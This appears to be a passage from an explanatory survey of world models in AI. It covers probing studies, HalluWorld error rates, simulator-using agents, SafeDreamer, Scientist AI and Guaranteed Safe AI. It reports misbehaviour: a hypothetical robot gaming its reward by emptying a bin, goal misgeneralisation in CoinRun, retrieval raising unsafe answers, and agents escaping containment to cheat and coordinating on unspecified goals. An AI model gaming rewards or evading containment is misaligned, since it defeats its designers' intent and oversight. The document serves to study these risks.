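next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration,

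and the acceleration depends only on the distance and direction to the sun when the sun's mass is fixed.

This shows that the same kind of network can learn different world models from the same orbits. But the researchers chose the two-position limit because they already knew the law, and they kept the sun's mass constant, unlike the earlier study. They relied on probes, so they did not show that the network used the forces. They suggest that a force-based model would make better predictions in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. On familiar orbits, the network that used ellipses made more accurate predictions.

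### What each method can show

The studies seem to disagree partly because they test different things:

| Method | What a good result shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the next step is legal | The model follows the rules in the cases tested. | It may track only what it needs for the next step. |
| Probing | The model's internal activity contains the state of the world. | The model may not use this information. |
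| Editing the internal state | The model uses the information. | It may fail to use it in unfamiliar cases. |
| Comparing continuations and adding detours | The model behaves consistently in the cases tested. | If it fails, the map may be wrong, or the model may have lost its place. |
| Training on a new task | The model can apply what it learned elsewhere. | If it fails, the data format or the training may be to blame. |

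A developer who only needs to know whether a system is safe to use should give the most weight to detours and new tasks, because they test behaviour outside the usual cases. Probes and edits are more useful for deciding how to fix a failure, because a network without a map needs different training data, while one that loses track of its position may need only practice on longer routes.

### What HalluWorld adds about general language models

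The Othello, taxi and orbit networks each learned a single domain. HalluWorld, the test by Liu and colleagues that scores answers against small simulated worlds, covers general-purpose language models. Besides the grid-like rooms, it includes chess positions and records of software work on a Linux computer. The table gives error rates for two models with extended reasoning:

| Kind of question | GPT-5.5: rooms / chess / Linux | Claude Opus 4.6: rooms / chess / Linux |
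|---|---|---|
| What the current observation shows | 0.4% / 0.0% / 0.9% | 1.7% / 22.7% / 9.5% |
| What earlier observations showed | 5.9% / 0.0% / 2.8% | 3.8% / 2.1% / 10.2% |
| Causes and effects | 25.3% / 1.0% / 0.9% | 25.2% / 48.0% / 10.4% |
| Questions that may have no definite answer | 0.1% / not tested / 23.1% | 3.4% / not tested / 39.4% |

GPT-5.5 had far more trouble with causes and effects in the rooms than in chess, so a weakness in one world may not appear in another. The questions also differ between worlds. Questions about the current chess position, such as whether a piece is defended, take some working out. The Linux questions about causes are often about events that have already happened.

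In chess, GPT-5.5's overall error rate was 0.3% with extended reasoning and 48.3% without it. Reasoning lets the model work through the position step by step, although it did not help Claude with causes and effects in the rooms.

Memory errors often came from failing to update old information. In one room, a river carries objects, and the models repeated positions from an outdated notice board instead of calculating how far the objects had moved. More generally, models tended to rely on written statements over what they could observe. Even strong models sometimes answered from a signpost that contradicted the scene. An accurate notice could also cause errors. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0% of the time with an accurate notice board and 28.4% without it.

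When a system combines retrieved documents with observations, the model may rely on a document that describes how things were an hour ago, even though a sensor reading is more recent. The developer should label each piece of information with its time and source, and test how the system handles conflicts between documents and observations.

Liu and colleagues also compared models that answered questions while moving through the rooms with models that only read a record of the same moves. Acting reduced the error rate of reasoning models by up to 13.2 percentage points, mainly on questions about causes and uncertainty, but it could increase errors on tasks that required a long memory. Seeing the results of actions can therefore help a language model, and a simulator could provide those results without the risk of acting in the real world.

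### Simulating an action before taking it

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave language-model agents a simulator as an optional tool. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action and decides whether to simulate it or carry it out.
2. If it chooses to simulate, the simulator returns the predicted result, and the real environment stays the same.
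3. If it chooses to act, the real environment changes and returns the actual result.
4. The software adds the result to the agent's record, and the agent decides what to do next.

The process ends when the agent reaches its goal or runs out of steps. For example, an agent trapped in a room could simulate breaking down the door, find it too strong, and then simulate crawling through an air vent. It would crawl through the real vent only after escaping that way in simulation.

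The researchers tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. The table gives averages across the four tasks:

| Model | Episodes with at least one simulation | Success without → with the simulator |
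|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 27% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% → 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% → 43% |
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% → 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% → 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.1% | 42% → 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 6.6% | 20% → 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 53.2% | 40% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22.1% | 37% → 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse with access to a perfect simulator. The usage rates imply 684 episodes per model, so changes of less than about five percentage points could be due to chance. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL 32B fell by more than that, but the small gains for the two GPT-5 models are within that range. When the researchers told agents to simulate before every action, average success fell on all four tasks.

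Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about pictures, with the video model Wan2.1 as the simulator. Five of the nine models used the simulator on fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never used it. No model's average accuracy changed by more than one percentage point. Overall, they estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predictions.

Some agents simulated the same actions repeatedly without making progress. Others used the simulator only to confirm their first idea, and sometimes kept that idea even when the prediction contradicted it. Episodes with more simulations tended to have lower success rates, though agents may have simulated more on harder tasks. Each simulation in the published procedure also uses one of the agent's limited steps, which may explain some of the harm.

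The result resembles the finding by Sims and colleagues that some offline agents failed even with the true simulator. A better world model doesn't help if the agent can't use its predictions. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate several actions and compare the results instead of checking one guess, and that developers should train them to do this, but they tested neither idea. PETS already compares simulated plans, and a developer could make a language-model agent do the same wherever software can score the result, for example by counting the boxes in place in Sokoban. Newer models may also use a simulator better without such help.

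### Choosing what the agent consults

Instead of using a learned simulator, an agent can run code that calculates the result of an action, or try the action in a test copy of the real system. Suppose an agent plans to delete old files from a company's server. A learned simulator would predict which files would disappear, and could be wrong about an unusual folder. A program could apply the deletion rule to a list of the files, and would give the exact answer if the list and the rule were right. Running the command on a copy of the server would also reveal problems that nobody had thought to include in the program, such as another application that stops working.

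| What the agent consults | Where it works best | How it can mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator | Situations that are hard to describe with rules, such as a robot handling cloth | It makes wrong predictions about cases that its training data did not cover. |
| Executable code | Calculations, games and other systems with known rules | The code leaves out a rule or starts from wrong information. |
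| Test copy of the real system | Software, websites and databases | The copy is out of date or lacks real users and outside services. |

Code or a test copy is usually the better choice where one is available, because neither has to guess a result from similar past cases. A learned simulator is more useful for physical scenes, where there may be no complete set of rules and no safe copy to experiment on. Qian and colleagues used exact copies for the control tasks and a learned video model only for the questions about pictures, so their results can't show how much this choice matters. They noticed that flaws in the generated video sometimes confused the agents, and that vague requests often led to poor simulations. Developers should therefore compare the options on the same tasks, and include an agent with no simulator.

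## Judging which unwanted behaviour grounding leaves in place

Grounding corrects a system's beliefs about facts and about the consequences of its actions, but the system's aim comes from other sources, such as the reward, the training examples or the user's instructions. For example, a test copy of a company's server can show an agent exactly which files a command would delete, but not whether anyone wants them deleted. A system with accurate beliefs can therefore still pursue the wrong aim, and may do so more effectively.

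### A better model with a worse result

Suppose a cleaning robot has 40 minutes in a room with ten pieces of litter. It earns 1 point for each piece it puts in the bin, which takes a minute. Emptying the bin onto the floor also takes a minute and loses the robot a point. The designer wants a clean floor.

The robot compares two plans. It can collect the ten pieces and stop, or it can empty the bin whenever the floor is clean and start again, which leaves time for 37 deliveries and three emptyings. Its first world model, which learned from records in which nobody emptied a bin, wrongly predicts that the litter stays inside. A better model correctly predicts that the litter falls out.

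| Plan | Points predicted by the first model | Points predicted by the better model | Points earned | Minutes with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and stop | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Empty the bin and repeat | 7 | 34 | 34 | 0 |

With the first model, the robot cleans the room. The better model removes an extrapolation error, and the robot then earns more than three times as many points, but the floor never stays clean. The robot is exploiting an error in the reward rather than in the world model, so this is not model exploitation. Comparing predicted with collected reward would not reveal the problem, because both are 34. The designer has to measure the intended result separately, for example by counting the minutes the floor is clean.

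*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal misspecification, and argues that the more computing power an AI has for planning, the more it can amplify a small ambiguity in its instructions. But a better model helps when the reward matches the designer's wishes.

### Extrapolating a goal instead of a fact

An agent can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

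This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. It is an extrapolation error, because the training levels never had a coin anywhere else. But the agent did not get a fact wrong, as it would if it misjudged a new kind of jump and fell. Both "go to the coin" and "go right" fit every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

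Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent, trained where keys were scarce, earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

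In CoinRun, the agent's value estimates were highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through every time, leaving the area with the highest value estimates. The policy and the value estimates therefore reflected different wrong goals, so correcting the estimates might not correct the behaviour.

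These agents had no world model, so the experiments don't show whether one would have helped. Better predictions of movement would probably not be enough, because a planning agent also has to predict rewards. A reward model trained on the same levels could learn that reaching the wall earns the points. Planning with the game's true reward rule would lead the agent to the coin, but for most real tasks nobody can write down such a rule.

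More varied training did help. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins throughout the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. The maze needed more variation. In a version with cheese near one corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

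*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent, ACE, that kept learning in the changed levels without rewards. It went back for a coin in a situation where a standard agent got stuck. The standard agent still collected the coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.5%, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding hazards. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often an agent would reach the goal by accident.

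### Retrieval and harmful requests

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a Bloomberg study by An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), tested whether models still refuse when given retrieved documents. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

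Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, with large increases in unsafe answers. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful documents can't explain most of this, because in 94.7% of cases none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. The table compares the share of unsafe answers without documents with the share in those harmless cases:

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents |
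|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% |

Gemma's low rate is misleading. The model was generally poor at using documents, and in a separate test it refused 22.2% of harmless questions.

Some models used harmless material for harmful purposes. One drew on a document about how to counter climate-change denial to write a speech promoting denial. Models also added their own knowledge despite the instruction not to. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over to prompts that ask a model to work from sources. If so, retrieval can itself cause an extrapolation error by putting the model in a situation its safety training did not cover.

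The instructions also differed between the arms, so they may account for some of the increase. But unsafe answers became more common as the number of documents grew, which suggests that the documents contributed too. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current ones. A developer who adds retrieval to a model should still retest its refusals with the documents in place.

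### Predicting costs as well as rewards

A world model can make an agent safer if the designer can specify what the agent should avoid. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) extends DreamerV3 to predict cost, a number that measures harm such as collisions. One version plans much like PETS, but its world model predicts the cost of each action sequence as well as the reward. If enough sequences stay below a cost limit, the agent ranks those by reward. Otherwise, it ranks all the sequences by cost, lowest first.

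With a cost limit of 1, for example, a plan with a reward of 8 and no cost would beat one with a reward of 10 and a cost of 3, if there were enough safe plans. A faster version trains a policy in advance to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, and raises λ when the cost is over the limit.

In five simulated navigation tasks with camera images, the faster version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a world model, with a 94.3% lower safety cost. In two of the tasks, SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's reward with almost no safety cost. This is good evidence that an agent can use predicted safety costs to avoid harmful actions without losing much performance. The comparison with LAMBDA is less clear because LAMBDA uses the first version of Dreamer, so some of the improvement may come from SafeDreamer's newer design.

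SafeDreamer's ability to reduce safety violations depended heavily on how its world model was built and trained. But an accurate model wasn't enough by itself. A planner with the true simulator had trouble avoiding moving obstacles because it simulated only a limited number of steps ahead and had no estimate of later violations.

The method also covers only the harms in the cost function. A large enough penalty for emptying the bin would stop the cleaning robot's trick, but the designer would include one only if they anticipated the trick.

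### Scientist AI

Two proposals would make an explicit world model the basis for controlling far more capable systems. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and worked together towards goals that nobody had specified.

Bengio and his co-authors proposed an alternative in 2025, a system called Scientist AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and gives each one a weight proportional to

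prior probability × probability of the data if the theory is true.

The prior gives more weight to short theories. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, using these weights. In practice, neural networks would approximate both steps.

The system could act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one gives an action a 10% chance of causing harm and the other gives it none. The average is 5%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action. The same averaging could apply to unclear instructions. If the cleaning robot's instruction were "keep the floor clean", emptying the bin would violate most plausible interpretations.

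An obvious objection is that nobody may be able to build a good enough world model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident model contains "false treasures", which attract an agent but don't exist in reality. Averaging over theories is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the system has found the theories that predict harm. They accept that no feasible search can guarantee this, and they make several replies:

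- The system can start with all existing scientific theories.
- It can estimate its own error and use a stricter limit when it is unsure.
- More computing power brings its answers closer to the correct probabilities given the data.
- A world model may be simpler than it seems. The rules of Go fit on a page, although playing well takes a large neural network.

These replies are only partly convincing. Programmers already knew the rules of Go, while the video models that Kang and colleagues trained had to learn simple laws of motion from data and failed. More computing power can't reveal a hazard if the data contains no sign of it. As of 2025, researchers had tried the proposed methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

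Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop a formal argument for the part that makes predictions. The predictor's training data separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain people's statements without adopting their goals. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers, and nothing in the training favours such errors. But the theorem measures danger by the probabilities that follow from the available data, not by what is true. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing data, so it doesn't answer the objection about the world model. They also specify what the data-labelling step must achieve,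 but don't give a complete algorithm for it.

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, calls the argument "not an absolute guarantee" in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) and proposes experiments to test the argument's assumptions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and controls on the whole system, which would provide some protection if Scientist AI's predictions were wrong.

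### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors also include Bengio, want evidence stronger than a good test record. Their approach has three components:

- **A world model** describes how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

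For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car, the road and other road users, and the specification would include traffic rules. The car would also monitor whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a simpler backup system if they don't.

The proof applies to the real world only as far as the world model matches it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. Level 0 means having no world model, and level 5 means using safety specifications that hold in every possible world and so need no model. A learned simulator whose workings people can't inspect, like Dreamer's, is at level 1. Causal models that experts have fully checked are at level 3, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics are at level 4.

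They give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. First, the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001, this is 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. The developer also needs a reliable value for ε, which is hardest to get for situations the data doesn't cover.

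Their second answer is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. But that model might exist only inside a network that nobody can inspect. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity. They suggest listing a range of possible human behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe under all of them, though a wide range could rule out most useful actions.

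Third, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least makes these visible. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them easier to get right.

Even a perfect world model would not fix a flawed specification. A verifier could certify the cleaning robot's trick if the specification prohibited only collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may stop tracking real harm once a system optimises for it.

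Progress has been greatest where people can state both the rules and the goal exactly. Software can already translate some simple kinds of program into another language with a proof that the two versions are equivalent. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that measure how far a simplified world model departs from the original, and others that use learned models to improve a policy with a formal guarantee. But it presents agents that combine learning and verification as a goal for future research.
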